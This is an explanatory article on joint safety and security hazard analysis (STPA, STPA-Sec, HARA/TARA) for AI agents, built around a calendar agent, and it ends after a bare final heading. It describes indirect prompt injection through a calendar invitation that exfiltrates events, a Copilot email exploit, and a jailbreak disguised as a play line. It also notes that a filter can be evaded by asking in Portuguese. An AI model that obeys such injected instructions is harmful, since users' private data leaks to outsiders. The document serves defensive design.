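# Joint safety and security hazard analysis for prompt injection and jailbreaks in AI agents

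## Hazards, attacks and the manipulation of AI agents

Joint safety and security hazard analysis examines a system for accidents and attacks at the same time. Engineers developed it for systems such as cars and industrial plants, where a valve may stay open because a sensor has failed or because someone has broken into the control network, and the harm is the same either way. An AI agent is a language model that plans and acts by calling tools such as email, databases or program code, and an outsider can sometimes redirect it by writing text that it will read. This kind of attack requires no stolen password or broken part, so it is not obvious that a method developed for physical equipment and networks can describe it.

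### An agent that keeps a calendar

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as working in a loop. In each round, the model plans and decides whether to call a tool, and the result of any call goes back to the model for the next round. Whatever a tool returns, such as a web page or the body of an email, therefore joins the user's request and the developer's standing instructions in the model's context, which is one running text. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, add memory, which carries information from one interaction to the next. They also explain that mistakes are more serious in an agent than in a chatbot, because a filter can stop a harmful sentence before anyone reads it but can't stop an email the agent has already sent.

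Doshi and colleagues work with an agent small enough to hold in one's head. It looks after a user's calendar and, after each edit, resolves any clash between appointments. It has three tools:

- `list_events` returns all events with their details.
- `update_event` changes the details of an event.
- `send_email` sends a message to an address.

A fixed program would struggle to resolve meeting clashes because they rarely have one right solution. Somebody has to delay, cancel or move a meeting, and the other participants need to know and may want to negotiate. Doshi and colleagues deliberately chose an agent with a narrow scope because a wider scope makes it harder to specify precisely what an agent must not do.

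Even this agent can do harm. In their example, the user enters "STD treatment appointment" for noon the next day, which conflicts with a one-hour work meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to three o'clock, the user agrees, and the agent's email to colleagues discloses the medical appointment. No attacker was involved and no tool malfunctioned, since `list_events` is supposed to return details and `send_email` delivered the text it received. The harm came from combining a tool that reads everything, a tool that writes to anyone, and a model that failed to keep the reason for the change out of the message.

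### Losses and hazards

Safety engineers have terms for such cases, though they do not all use them the same way. Leveson and Thomas (2018) wrote the handbook for STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method that looks for unsafe interactions between working parts as well as for broken ones. They start from losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders will not accept, such as death, injury, a failed mission or a leak of sensitive information. A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions.

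Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear power plant. Whether people die after a release of radioactive material depends on the release, the wind and the location of the nearest city. Engineers control only the release, so the release is the hazard, and the wind and the city belong to the environment. A hazard can therefore occur without causing a loss, for example if the wind blows the material away from people. Not every risky state is a hazard, because Leveson and Thomas reserve the word for states that the system should never enter. An aircraft in flight may crash, but being in flight is not a hazard because aircraft are meant to fly.

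For the calendar agent, the loss is the user's privacy, and the hazard is that a message with private event details is on its way to someone with no right to them. Bob might delete the message unread, in which case the loss would not occur. This description of the hazard mentions no cause, as Leveson and Thomas require. The analyst looks for causes such as "brake failure" and "operator is distracted" later, and the hazard should read the same whether a technical failure, a design error or a person brought it about. Malice can easily be left out of the description too, and much of the case for joint analysis depends on leaving it out.

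There would be little need to analyse the calendar agent under a narrower definition of hazard. The International Electrotechnical Commission's technical report *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019) adopts the industrial safety standard's definition of a hazard as a "potential source of harm". The standard defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, property or the environment, and a leaked appointment is hard to fit into any of these categories.

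AI policy uses "hazard" in yet another sense. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. Harm includes injury, disrupted infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. The paper defines an AI hazard as an event, circumstance or series of events that could plausibly lead to an incident, and it counts near misses as hazards.

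Suppose the user notices the medical appointment in a draft and stops the email. Under the OECD's definition, an AI hazard has just occurred, and someone could report it as an event. An STPA analyst would have listed the hazard before anyone installed the agent, and it would stay on the list even if the agent never came near it. The two senses overlap slightly, because the OECD's wording includes a "circumstance" and Perset and Aranda also count elements of an AI system's design, training and operating context. But they serve different purposes. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a system that sorts news reports into incidents and hazards to give policymakers evidence. A designer needs a short list of forbidden states (Leveson and Thomas advise no more than seven to ten) from which to derive what the system must do. From here on, "hazard"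 means a forbidden state, as in STPA.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

The same appointment can leak by another route, which Doshi and colleagues do not work through. Suppose the calendar accepts invitations from outside the company. An attacker sends an invitation to a plausible meeting, with a line in the description telling the assistant to confirm by email and include the user's other events for the week. The next time the user edits the calendar, `list_events` returns every event with its details, which brings the line into the model's context. The model follows it and uses `send_email` to send the week's events to the attacker. The user has typed nothing unusual. A rule that the agent may write only to participants in a meeting would not prevent this, because the attacker is a participant.

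In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent obeys them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an exploit of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, in which testers placed malicious instructions in an email and could extract sensitive information without the user's knowledge.

The weakness lies in the single running text. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, generative models combine the data and instruction channels, so anyone who can alter the data may be able to give the model instructions. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" for this mixing of trusted and untrusted content. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, published under the name simonw, he explains that the term comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs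 commands smuggled in as data. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) would rather drop the comparison. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* argues that developers who train models to prioritize instructions over data, or who label the data as data, are trying to impose a distinction that the technology does not have. The NCSC prefers the term "inherently confusable deputy", where a confused deputy is a program that uses its authority for the wrong party. The calendar agent fits this description because it is allowed to read the user's whole calendar and send email for the user, and an attacker who is allowed to do neither can use the invitation to make the agent do both.

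Two other attacks go by similar names. In direct prompt injection the user types instructions meant to override those of the developer, for instance by telling a company's calendar agent that its rule against emailing outsiders no longer applies. A jailbreak is input that makes a model do what its training or rules tell it to refuse, such as composing a threatening letter to a colleague. The attacks differ in who stands on which side:

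| Attack | Who attacks | Who typically suffers | Which rule breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The operator, or others whose data the agent can reach | The developer's instructions for this application |
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party who controls something the agent reads | Often the user | The limit on whose instructions the agent should follow |
| Jailbreak | Usually the user | Often people outside the conversation | The restrictions on what the model may produce or do |

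The rows overlap because "injection" describes how an attack reaches the model, while "jailbreak" describes the kind of rule it breaks. One attack can be both, and NIST describes hidden instructions that use jailbreak techniques. Willison instead uses "jailbreaking" for cases where an attacker tricks the model directly, and treats it as a separate issue from prompt injection.

The user's role matters more to a hazard analyst. Against an indirect injection, the user is a possible safeguard, since the agent can ask for approval before it sends an email. That approval gives no protection when the user is the attacker. An analysis that lists the user only as a person to protect will miss attacks by the user.

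### Two professions

Traditionally, a safety engineer would handle the leak caused by the agent's own mistake, and a security engineer would handle the leak caused by the invitation. Safety analysis developed around parts that wear out. In Leveson and Thomas's example, moisture gets into a pressure tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, and the tank bursts at some operating pressure. Engineers estimate how likely each event in the chain is, combine the estimates, and put barriers between the events. This calculation assumes that the events are random in the statistical sense. Leveson and Thomas object that software and people already fail to meet that assumption.

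The IEC's report defines an attack as an assault that derives from an "intelligent threat", a deliberate attempt to get past a system's security services and violate its security policy. Unlike corrosion or other accidental causes of failure, an attacker can look for the weaknesses that inspectors missed. Security engineers therefore start with threats and vulnerabilities. A threat is someone or something with the potential to exploit a weakness and cause a loss, and a vulnerability is the weakness. In the calendar case, the sender of the invitation is the threat, and the vulnerability is that the agent treats text from `list_events` as if the user had typed it. Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, connect the vocabularies of safety and security by asking how the system came to be in a vulnerable state, which the threat then exploits to produce the loss.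 A vulnerable state in this sense is closely related to a hazard.

The safety and security professions each wrote their own standards. Industrial plants have IEC 61508 for functional safety and IEC 62443 for the security of automation and control systems. Car makers have ISO 26262 for safety, with an analysis of hazards (HARA), and ISO/SAE 21434 for cybersecurity, with an analysis of threats (TARA). The separation extends to staff. The IEC's report defines a "safety domain" and a "security domain" as the work of assigned persons or organisations under one standard or the other. It also warns that basic terms such as "safety", "security" and "risk" may be consistent within each family of standards but conflict when someone applies both.

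Safety and security were easier to keep apart while plants had few connections to the outside. The IEC committee took up the subject because wireless links, from single sensors to whole plants and grids, had raised concern that a security incident could disable a safety function. A security measure can also cause disruption without an attack, even when it works as its makers intended. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices disabled all the rental cars, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

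The IEC committee asked whether engineers should manage safety and security cooperatively, as one integrated system, or separately. There are three positions on this for AI agents. Supporters of joint analysis, among them Leveson (2020), want a single study that starts from the losses and covers both accidental and malicious causes. Supporters of linked analyses would let safety and security engineers keep their own methods and standards, as long as they share their findings with each other. Others would rely on red teaming, which means attacking the agent as an adversary would and fixing the weaknesses found.

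## The case for one analysis of accidents and attacks

In 2013, Young and Leveson introduced STPA-Sec, which extends STPA by adding deliberate attacks to the causes of unsafe commands. They meant it for teams of security specialists, operators and experts on the system. Its supporters make the fullest case for a single analysis of accidents and attacks. They grant that an attacker intends harm and a failing sensor does not, but they do not think engineers should divide their work by intent.

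### The argument from losses

Leveson argues that stakeholders want to avoid losses whatever their cause. She therefore defines safety as freedom from losses, which makes security a part of safety. She admits that people can define the words as they like, but says that engineers who define either word narrowly will also consider a narrower range of solutions.

Many losses involve no broken part, as with the rental cars on the ferry. Leveson and Thomas also describe the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines on landing. Sensors on the legs signalled the landing, but they also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Such signals were normal for these sensors, but the software's requirements omitted them, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. STAMP, the model of accidents behind STPA, covers such cases by treating safety as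 a problem of control. An accident happens because the software, operators, managers and regulators in charge of a system did not keep it within safe limits. Either a broken part or an attack can be the reason.

A controller, whether a person or a program, chooses commands based on its process model, which represents the state of the system it controls. If the process model is wrong, the command may be wrong too, whatever caused the error. Leveson's example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. In her account, the controller's process model had the wrong speed for the centrifuges, so the controller ordered them to spin faster when they were already at maximum speed. A faulty sensor or a confused operator could have led to the same order.

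Designers also have more control over their own system than over its attackers. Attackers are numerous and change their methods, so a defence against one attacker may not stop the next. The system's weaknesses are fewer, and removing one can defeat attacks that nobody has predicted. Analysts who use STPA-Sec therefore consider attackers only after they have identified which system states would be harmful.

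If this argument is right, enforcing one constraint may prevent both an accident and an attack. Leveson requires that the centrifuges never exceed a maximum speed. She suggests a mechanical limiter, which would work against both the worm and human error.

The limiter is a favourable example because a worm cannot rewrite a piece of metal. If the plant had relied instead on a second program that read the speed from the same data line, that program would have caught an operator's slip, but a worm that falsified the readings would have defeated it. A safeguard against an accident can therefore fail against an attack that leads to the same hazard. It will work against both only if it does not depend on anything the attacker can alter.

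Blokland and Reniers, writing in the same 2020 volume as Leveson, think that intent matters more than she allows. Safety engineers can learn from statistics because accidents recur in similar forms. Adversaries keep inventing new tactics, so past attacks are a poorer guide and security analysis needs other tools, such as game theory. This objection is weaker against STPA than against methods that multiply probabilities, because an STPA analyst considers the worst case and assigns no probabilities. But it is a reason to doubt that malice only adds a few scenarios at the end of an analysis. A list of accidental causes may stabilize over the years, whereas attackers can study whatever safeguards the analysts have chosen and look for a way around them.

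### STPA in four steps

Leveson and Thomas divide STPA into four steps and illustrate them with the wheel brakes of an aircraft. The analysts first agree on losses and hazards, then restate each hazard as a constraint. If the hazard is that aircraft violate the minimum separation, the constraint is that they must maintain it. A further constraint requires someone to detect any violation and prevent a collision. Constraints at this stage don't specify a solution. For the calendar agent, one constraint would forbid messages that disclose private event details to people with no right to them, without specifying whether a filter, a fixed rule or a human reviewer enforces this.

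The second step produces a control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Controllers appear above the things they control, with commands going down and feedback going up. Each controller has a process model and a control algorithm, which it uses to choose commands. In the calendar example, the user is at the top and sends requests to the agent. The agent sends `update_event` and `send_email` commands down to the calendar and the mail system, and the results of `list_events` come back up as feedback.

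The arrows in the diagram represent functions, not physical connections, so a single arrow from a pilot to a drone may cover a button, a network switch, a radio transmitter and a satellite. An arrow also does not imply obedience, since the diagram has to allow for pilots who disobey air traffic control when the safety of the flight requires it.

In the third step, the analysts go through every command and look for contexts in which it would create a hazard. A command can do so in four ways:

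- The controller does not give it.
- The controller gives it.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops it too soon or continues it too long.

Leveson and Thomas call these categories provably complete, but the contexts are open-ended and analysts have to think of them. A finished entry includes the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the resulting hazard. For example, the automatic brake gives no brake command during the landing roll although the crew has armed it, so the aircraft slows too little. The context must describe the true state of the system, because any error in the controller's model of that state is listed as a cause. Analysts must keep an entry even if a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may fail in the worst case. For the calendar agent, a leak would stay on the list even if the user sees every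 draft.

The fourth step explains how each unsafe control action could come about, and how a correct command could fail to take effect. The automatic brake might do nothing because its process model shows the aircraft still in the air. That could happen if the wheels skim over water on a wet runway, so that they turn too slowly to signal a landing, or if a switch fails. The attacker appears only here. The first three steps are the same for safety and security, and in the fourth the analysts consider an adversary at four places in the control loop. The examples in this table come from Leveson and Thomas, except that they give no specific attack on the control algorithm:

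| Place in the loop | Accidental cause | Malicious cause |
|---|---|---|
| Control algorithm | Slow processing delays the brake command | An adversary introduces the flaw |
| Feedback and other information | The wheels turn too slowly on a wet runway | An adversary fakes a low wheel speed |
| Path of the command | A wiring error stops the brake command | An adversary floods the connection and blocks the command |
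| Controlled process | An earlier command has put the brakes into another mode, so they ignore the automatic brake | An adversary sends the command that puts them into that mode |

The last row best supports the argument for joint analysis. In both cases the brakes are in the same mode and do not respond to the same command, and the cases differ only in who changed the mode. The analysts consider whether an adversary could inject, fake, alter, intercept or read information and commands in transit. The instructions give little guidance beyond that.

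### The calendar agent, step by step

The table below is this reference's own illustration, not a published analysis. It applies the four steps to Doshi and colleagues' agent and lists two losses, two hazards and four unsafe control actions. A final row adds a jailbreak. The table omits the fourth type of error because sending an email and changing an event are single acts with no duration.

| Loss | Hazard | Unsafe control action | Accidental scenario | Malicious scenario |
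|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's privacy | Private event details are on their way to someone with no right to them | The agent gives `send_email` with details of an event to which the recipient has no invitation | The agent explains to Bob why the meeting has moved and mentions the medical appointment | An outsider's invitation tells the agent to confirm by email and include the week's events |
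| A missed meeting | The calendar shows a time that the people concerned have not accepted or do not know about | The agent does not give `send_email` after moving a shared meeting | After a long session, the agent's process model wrongly shows that Bob has had a message | A participant who wants Bob to stay away writes in the event's notes that Bob already knows |
| A missed meeting | As above | The agent gives `update_event` for an event that the user did not ask to change | Two events have the same title, and the agent picks the wrong one | An invitation tells the agent to move the user's meeting with a client to the next day |
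| A missed meeting | As above | The agent gives `update_event` before the other participants have accepted the new time | Bob notes that three o'clock "might work", and the agent takes this for a yes | Another participant writes in the notes that Bob has accepted |
| *Jailbreak:* harm to a colleague | A threatening message is on its way to someone | The agent gives `send_email` with a threat in the text | The user asks for a firm reminder, and the agent's wording goes much too far | The user presents the threat as a line from a play and asks the agent to send it to "the actor", who is the colleague |

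The first four rows support the claim that one list of unsafe control actions can cover both accidents and attacks. They support the claim about shared safeguards only for carefully chosen safeguards. A filter that blocks any email containing the title of another event would probably stop the accidental leak to Bob, but an attacker could get past it by asking for the week's events in Portuguese. If the agent could only enter the old and new times of a meeting into a fixed message, it could not include the appointment either by accident or because of an attack. But it could no longer explain or negotiate, which was a large part of the reason for using a language model.

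The row about Bob's acceptance is similar. Reading Bob's note more closely would prevent the accident. Requiring the agent to rely on the calendar's record of who has accepted would prevent the attack as well, provided that only Bob can change his entry. An analyst who considered only accidents would have little reason to choose the stricter and more burdensome safeguard in either case, which is a practical reason to consider accidents and attacks together.

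Some of the malicious scenarios give the agent false information, as when a participant writes that Bob has accepted, which is much like faking a wheel speed. Others give it orders, as when an invitation tells the agent what to do. Instructions hidden in feedback are harder to place in a control structure than false readings.

In the jailbreak, the attacker is the person at the top of the control structure. The victim is a colleague, so the unsafe control action leads to neither of the original hazards. Leveson and Thomas regard such an entry as a sign that the list of hazards may be incomplete, so the analyst adds a new hazard and a new loss. Much of the method then applies. STPA does not assume that a controller should obey every order from above, so the analyst can easily state a constraint that the agent must refuse to send threats. The story about the play puts a false belief into the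 agent's process model, which is an ordinary cause of unsafe commands.

The guidance on where to look for an adversary is the weak point. The analyst will check the path of the user's command, where an outsider could forge it, but a real user with bad intentions appears at none of the four places. Leveson and Thomas leave unsafe orders from a higher controller to the third step, in which analysts examine that controller's own commands. Analysts will therefore find the jailbreak if they examine the user's requests as critically as the agent's emails, but they may miss it if they treat the user as the source of legitimate goals. They also have fewer safeguards to choose from than an airline, which can train its pilots. The developer of a calendar agent has little control over the user, so the constraint must apply to the agent or to something that checks its messages.

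### Early uses on language models

*Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024) is an early example of applying STPA to a language model. Schulker, a data scientist at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, considered a tool that would search military planners' orders, which can each run to more than a hundred pages, and answer questions about them. One loss was a planning decision based on faulty information, and the corresponding hazard was a wrong answer. The fault might lie in the search or in the language model's response, and possible constraints included better data selection and automated testing.

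Schulker listed 17 unsafe control actions. Some describe poor performance, such as a search that returns irrelevant records or a model that gives a false answer. In others, which concern security, the model shares information it should not or the system gives access to unauthorized people. In one, a human fails to check the output. The entry about information the model should not share mentions neither a mistake nor an attacker, so it covers both, as advocates of joint analysis would want. But most of the entries omit the context, which Leveson and Thomas consider essential, so a designer who reads "the model gives a false answer" cannot tell when a false answer would be dangerous.

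Schulker then compared the list with the available ways of measuring language models. As of January 2024, some measures were irrelevant to the losses in question, and the research literature offered no help in measuring the risks to cybersecurity and information security. Researchers have since built many safety tests for agents, and Li and colleagues compared them in 2026. Schulker's comparison still shows that hazard analysis can be useful without finding new hazards, because it can reveal which known hazards nobody is measuring.

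Charnetzki and Pomales (2025), in *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, built on this work at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that advises the US government. They studied retrieval-based systems, in which a language model answers from documents that a search component has found. Even experts had found it hard to list hazards from a blank page, and long lists overwhelmed the managers and users who had to set priorities. Charnetzki and Pomales therefore reduced the hazards to six typical scenarios and rated them for a fictional system for business intelligence:

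| Scenario | Technical risk | Severity for the mission | Red teaming among the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious user succeeds in generating malicious content | High | Moderate | Yes |
| A user puts the system to unauthorized use | Low | Moderate | Yes |
| The system produces unacceptable content in reply to a harmless request | Low | Low | Yes |
| Poor output goes unnoticed | High | High | No |
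| The user cannot correct poor output | Low | High | No |
| The user relies on the system too much or too little | Moderate | Moderate | No |

This analysis rates malicious and innocent use together on one scale, and the highest combined rating goes to a scenario without an attacker. A team that only attacked the system would have had no reason to look for that scenario. The example shows how a joint list lets a team weigh the two kinds of problem against each other when it decides what to test. Because the ratings are expert judgements about an invented case, they do not show that unnoticed errors are generally worse than attacks. Red teaming is one of several tests in the scheme.

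The list departs from STPA by including harmful content twice, once with a malicious user and once with a harmless request. Leveson and Thomas would describe a single hazard and treat the two situations as different causes of it. All six scenarios concern the user, the system or the quality of the output, and none covers indirect prompt injection through the retrieved documents. A joint analysis therefore does not guarantee that analysts will think of every kind of attacker.

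*Hazard Analysis of Military AI Systems Using STPA-Sec* (Harguess, 2025) applied the security extension to a decision-support system that combined generative and predictive models. Its examples of unsafe control include AI output that bypasses validation, late feedback when time is short, and an interface that undermines the operator's trust. All of these can happen without an adversary, but an adversary could also exploit them.

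The work involved may prevent many developers from doing anything similar. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, note that STPA takes much labour and expertise, which suits aircraft makers better than teams that release software quickly. They tested a partly automated version on a chatbot that recommends hiking trails, with OpenAI's GPT-4o producing most of the lists. For 20 groups of stakeholders, it found 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. They merged the hazards into 50, still several times the number that Leveson and Thomas recommend. The model went through all the losses in a few minutes for less than two dollars. Some of the results were useful, such as the hazard that the chatbot recommends a trail during dangerous conditions. Others, such as poor personalization, stretch the meaning of "hazard" and make the serious entries harder to find.

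A language model that performs a hazard analysis can become a target. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such tools and treats the language model, the program that validates its output and the engineer on call as controllers. The hazards it identifies include an unlogged call to the model, a report emailed while errors remain unresolved, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. The tampered description resembles an indirect prompt injection, and it appears in the same list as ordinary lapses in record-keeping. Of these early uses, this one is closest to the calendar agent, because the tool both reads text that an outsider may have altered and sends email.

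### Objections from security engineers

Analysts have used STPA-Sec on systems as different as a gas turbine and autonomous mining machines, and some of them have found it weak on security. Yu, Wagner and Luo (2020) collect the criticisms in *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*. The method gives analysts little guidance on how an attacker would cause an unsafe command. Its control structure omits data exchanges that are not directly involved in control. And since the method treats an attack mainly as another threat to safety, analysts may overlook security goals unrelated to safety, such as confidentiality.

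The 2018 handbook by Leveson and Thomas partly addresses the last criticism. It lists the leak of sensitive information as a possible loss, and disclosure to an adversary as something to consider in the fourth step. The calendar table can therefore represent the appointment leaked through a `send_email` command. But suppose the company hosting the model logs everything `list_events` returns, and an outsider can read the log. The same appointment leaks even though the agent has given no unsafe command. An analyst who starts from unsafe commands has no obvious place to record this leak.

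*STPA-SafeSec* (Friedberg, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2017) merges STPA and STPA-Sec into one method for systems such as power grids and water networks. As Yu and colleagues describe it, the method adds security constraints so that the analysis can cover security goals unrelated to safety. It also maps the abstract control structure onto real components, which matters because attackers break into particular machines and accounts. In the calendar agent, the single arrow for `send_email` would become a mail server, the password or token that gives access to it, and the program that connects the server to the model. An attacker could steal the token without touching the model.

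Yu and colleagues go further and replace the control structure with a diagram of data flows. Its basic unit is a function, which takes inputs, processes them by some algorithm and produces outputs, all within an environment that can affect the result. The four steps remain, with changes in each:

1. The analysts choose losses from a general list and use confidentiality, integrity and availability as prompts for finding weaknesses.
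2. They draw the functions and the data that pass between them.
3. For every function, they consider what happens if it does not run, if it runs under improper conditions (with false inputs, for instance, or with a risk of leaks), or if it takes too long.
4. They look for causes in the function itself, its inputs, the way other functions call it, the available computing power and the connections.

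With this extension, the analyst would find the readable log, because transmitting and storing event details are separate functions. The analyst would also consider the outsider's invitation, because the analysis requires establishing where each function's inputs come from.

Yu and colleagues compared the extension with STPA-Sec by applying both to a system that locks and unlocks a car by smartphone over Bluetooth. The extension, which analyses data flows, produced a counterpart to every STPA-Sec scenario and some additional ones. In one of these, an attacker uses so much computing power that a function misses its time limit. But a single scenario from the extension often corresponded to several from STPA-Sec. The extension showed which function a problem arises in, while STPA-Sec showed which use of the car it matters for. Yu and colleagues recommend the extension where data is the main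 asset and STPA-Sec where the main aim is to provide a service properly and securely. The calendar agent fits both descriptions.

The comparison is weak evidence that the extension finds more, because the same people carried out both analyses, and they acknowledge that this might have influenced the results. Their claim that STPA-Sec cannot identify the scenario about computing power also seems too strong. Leveson and Thomas list slow processing as a cause of late braking and tell analysts to consider whether an adversary could introduce such a flaw, so a careful analyst could have reached the scenario. The extension may instead help because its prompts mention computing power explicitly, so that fewer discoveries depend on the analyst's experience.

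A more serious limitation for joint analysis is that the car-key study leaves out accidents. Yu and colleagues assume that the system works properly unless someone interferes with it, and they exclude development errors and random hardware failures. They make the same assumption in a companion paper on vehicle software updates, *An STPA-Based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (Yu, Wagner and Luo, 2020), where they find 17 insecure behaviours and 23 scenarios, all within information security. They also explain that they abandoned the control structure because it is hard to work out what controls what in a system that mainly moves information. An AI agent is largely such a system.

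Yu and colleagues expect their approach to combine well with other versions of STPA, because specialists in different fields can follow the same steps. A team that also wanted to cover accidents could keep a control structure for safety and a data-flow diagram for security, and trace both to the same losses. The team would then have two analyses in the same format and would have to compare their results.

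## The case for separate safety and security analyses that exchange results

A team that draws separate safety and security diagrams within STPA still uses one method, whereas supporters of linked analyses would keep two. Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, call the two-method arrangement independent co-assurance. The safety and security teams work separately but meet at agreed points during development to share anything that might change the other team's conclusions.

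Johnson and Kelly accept that safety and security professionals have traditionally been too isolated from each other. A safety argument that ignores attackers deserves little confidence, and teams that never talk discover their conflicts late, when changes are expensive. But they think that unified methods ignore many difficulties of real projects, and that this is why no such method was widely used when they wrote.

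In practice, joint and linked analyses are not clearly distinct. *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods* (Chockalingam, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues, 2017) reviews seven methods that cover both accidents and attacks. In five of them, analysts assess safety and security in a fixed order, usually by completing a conventional safety analysis and then adding attacks to it.

### Reasons for keeping two methods

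One reason to keep the analyses separate is that the two professions work with different evidence. Blokland and Reniers argue that statistics are a better guide to accidents than to attacks. Johnson and Kelly add that safety engineers tend to assume a well-meaning operator, which is wrong for a jailbreak. The scale of the damage also differs. Wear affects cars one at a time, but according to *Open Problems when Mapping Automotive*, an attacker who finds a weakness in one car may be able to exploit it in every car of that model.

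This difference is smaller for software. VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), a non-binding guide from the German car industry association, explains that engineers can rarely obtain reliable failure statistics for software. They can use a fault tree to trace the causes of a software failure, but usually not to calculate its probability. Nobody has a failure rate for the calendar agent's accidental email to Bob either, so the argument from evidence is weaker for AI agents than for brakes.

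Security analyses also go out of date faster than safety analyses, and this argument for separating them is harder to dismiss. Johnson and Kelly note that several major security patches can appear in less time than one analysis takes. According to VDA, a safety analysis is complete when every known hazard has a safety goal, whereas a security analysis never ends, and the team has to review it after software updates or when the car gains a new connection. For the calendar agent, attackers might find a new way to hide instructions in an invitation every week, while the hazard of private details being sent to a stranger stays the same. A separate security team could update the attacks without changing the hazards. Supporters of STPA could reply that their method also allows this, because it considers attackers only in its fourth step.

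Separate analyses also make it clear who is accountable. A safety officer typically produces the safety analysis. For security, *Automotive Cybersecurity* (Lautenbach, 2025) describes the duties that UN Regulation 155 places on vehicle manufacturers. The regulation has applied in full since July 2024 and binds at least 54 countries. To get a new vehicle approved, a manufacturer must have a documented cybersecurity risk assessment that covers the whole vehicle and its supply chain, take appropriate security measures, be able to detect and respond to attacks, and keep log data for investigating them.

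Few people are qualified to take responsibility for both a safety analysis and a security analysis. Johnson and Kelly doubt that a specialist in one field has the knowledge or authority to judge effects in the other, and warn that such specialists may be overconfident. Lautenbach et al. designed their security method to be "aligned with, but separate from" the safety process because security requires different expertise. Security teams are also often small, so their members can't attend every safety workshop.

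Safety and security also conflict over secrecy. Safety engineers share information openly, and a regulator expects a transparent argument that the system is safe, but that argument can also show an attacker where the system is weak. Johnson and Kelly's framework therefore includes steps for restricting what the teams share. It also links the teams' records, so that when the security team changes the entry for a vulnerability, the related hazards are updated too. Johnson and Kelly present the framework as a candidate solution and describe the benefits they expect, but they don't report results from a project.

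### How car makers rate hazards

Cars offer the clearest example of two analyses with a defined relationship. The safety analysis, HARA, starts from a description of a function at the level of the whole vehicle. Analysts combine possible malfunctions with driving situations, such as a motorway or a car park, and rate each combination in three ways:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
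- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and rates how often the car is in the situation in question.
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and rates how easily the driver or others can still avoid harm. C3 means that they can hardly do so, if at all.

The ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how strictly engineers must develop and test the function. ISO 26262 gives the levels in a lookup table. If no rating is zero, simple addition leads to the same result:

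| S + E + C | Result |
|---|---|
| 6 or less | QM (ordinary quality management is enough) |
| 7 | ASIL A |
| 8 | ASIL B |
| 9 | ASIL C |
| 10 | ASIL D |

The analysts then write a safety goal for each hazard that needs one. A goal describes the required behaviour but not the technical solution. In VDA's example, the system must prevent the battery from overcharging.

Exposure in HARA refers to the driving situation, not the malfunction, so HARA doesn't require an estimate of how often a part or program will fail. This makes it easier to apply to attacks than its origins suggest.

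### How car makers rate attacks

The security analysis, TARA, starts from things worth protecting. ISO/SAE 21434 prescribes its activities and results but, as Lautenbach explains, leaves the method almost entirely to the manufacturer. Applied to the invitation that steals a week of appointments, the stages would look like this:

1. **Asset.** The team lists what needs protection, here the confidentiality of the event details.
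2. **Damage scenario.** It describes the harm, which is that a stranger learns of the user's medical appointment.
3. **Threat scenario.** It names the asset, the security property that the attack violates and a possible cause, as *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles* (2022) explains. Here the event details lose their confidentiality because the agent obeys text in an invitation.
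4. **Attack path.** It sets out the steps. The attacker sends the invitation, the user edits the calendar, `list_events` returns the hidden instructions, and the agent sends the email.
5. **Ratings.** It rates the impact of the damage on safety, finances, operation and privacy, and separately rates how feasible the attack path is.
6. **Risk and treatment.** It combines impact and feasibility into a risk, then decides whether to avoid, reduce, transfer or accept it. Risks that the team can neither transfer nor accept lead to cybersecurity goals.

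*Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) proposes using CAPEC, a catalogue of known attack patterns, to help find threats, damage and attack paths, so that teams don't have to think of every threat themselves.

The two analyses share one scale. According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), the safety part of the impact rating uses values based on ISO 26262. A security team can therefore reuse HARA's injury severity rating.

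The calendar agent shows how separate safety and security analyses can both miss a leak. A leaked appointment injures nobody, so it would receive S0, and VDA acknowledges that HARA does not detect risks unrelated to safety. TARA covers the leak through the invitation, but not the one that occurred when the agent mentioned the appointment to Bob, because no attacker was involved. VDA recommends having a data privacy evaluation before TARA begins, and the accidental leak would have to appear there. In a company without such an evaluation, nobody would be responsible for that leak, even though each team had done its work correctly. The STPA table for the same agent listed both leaks in one row.

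### What the teams must tell each other

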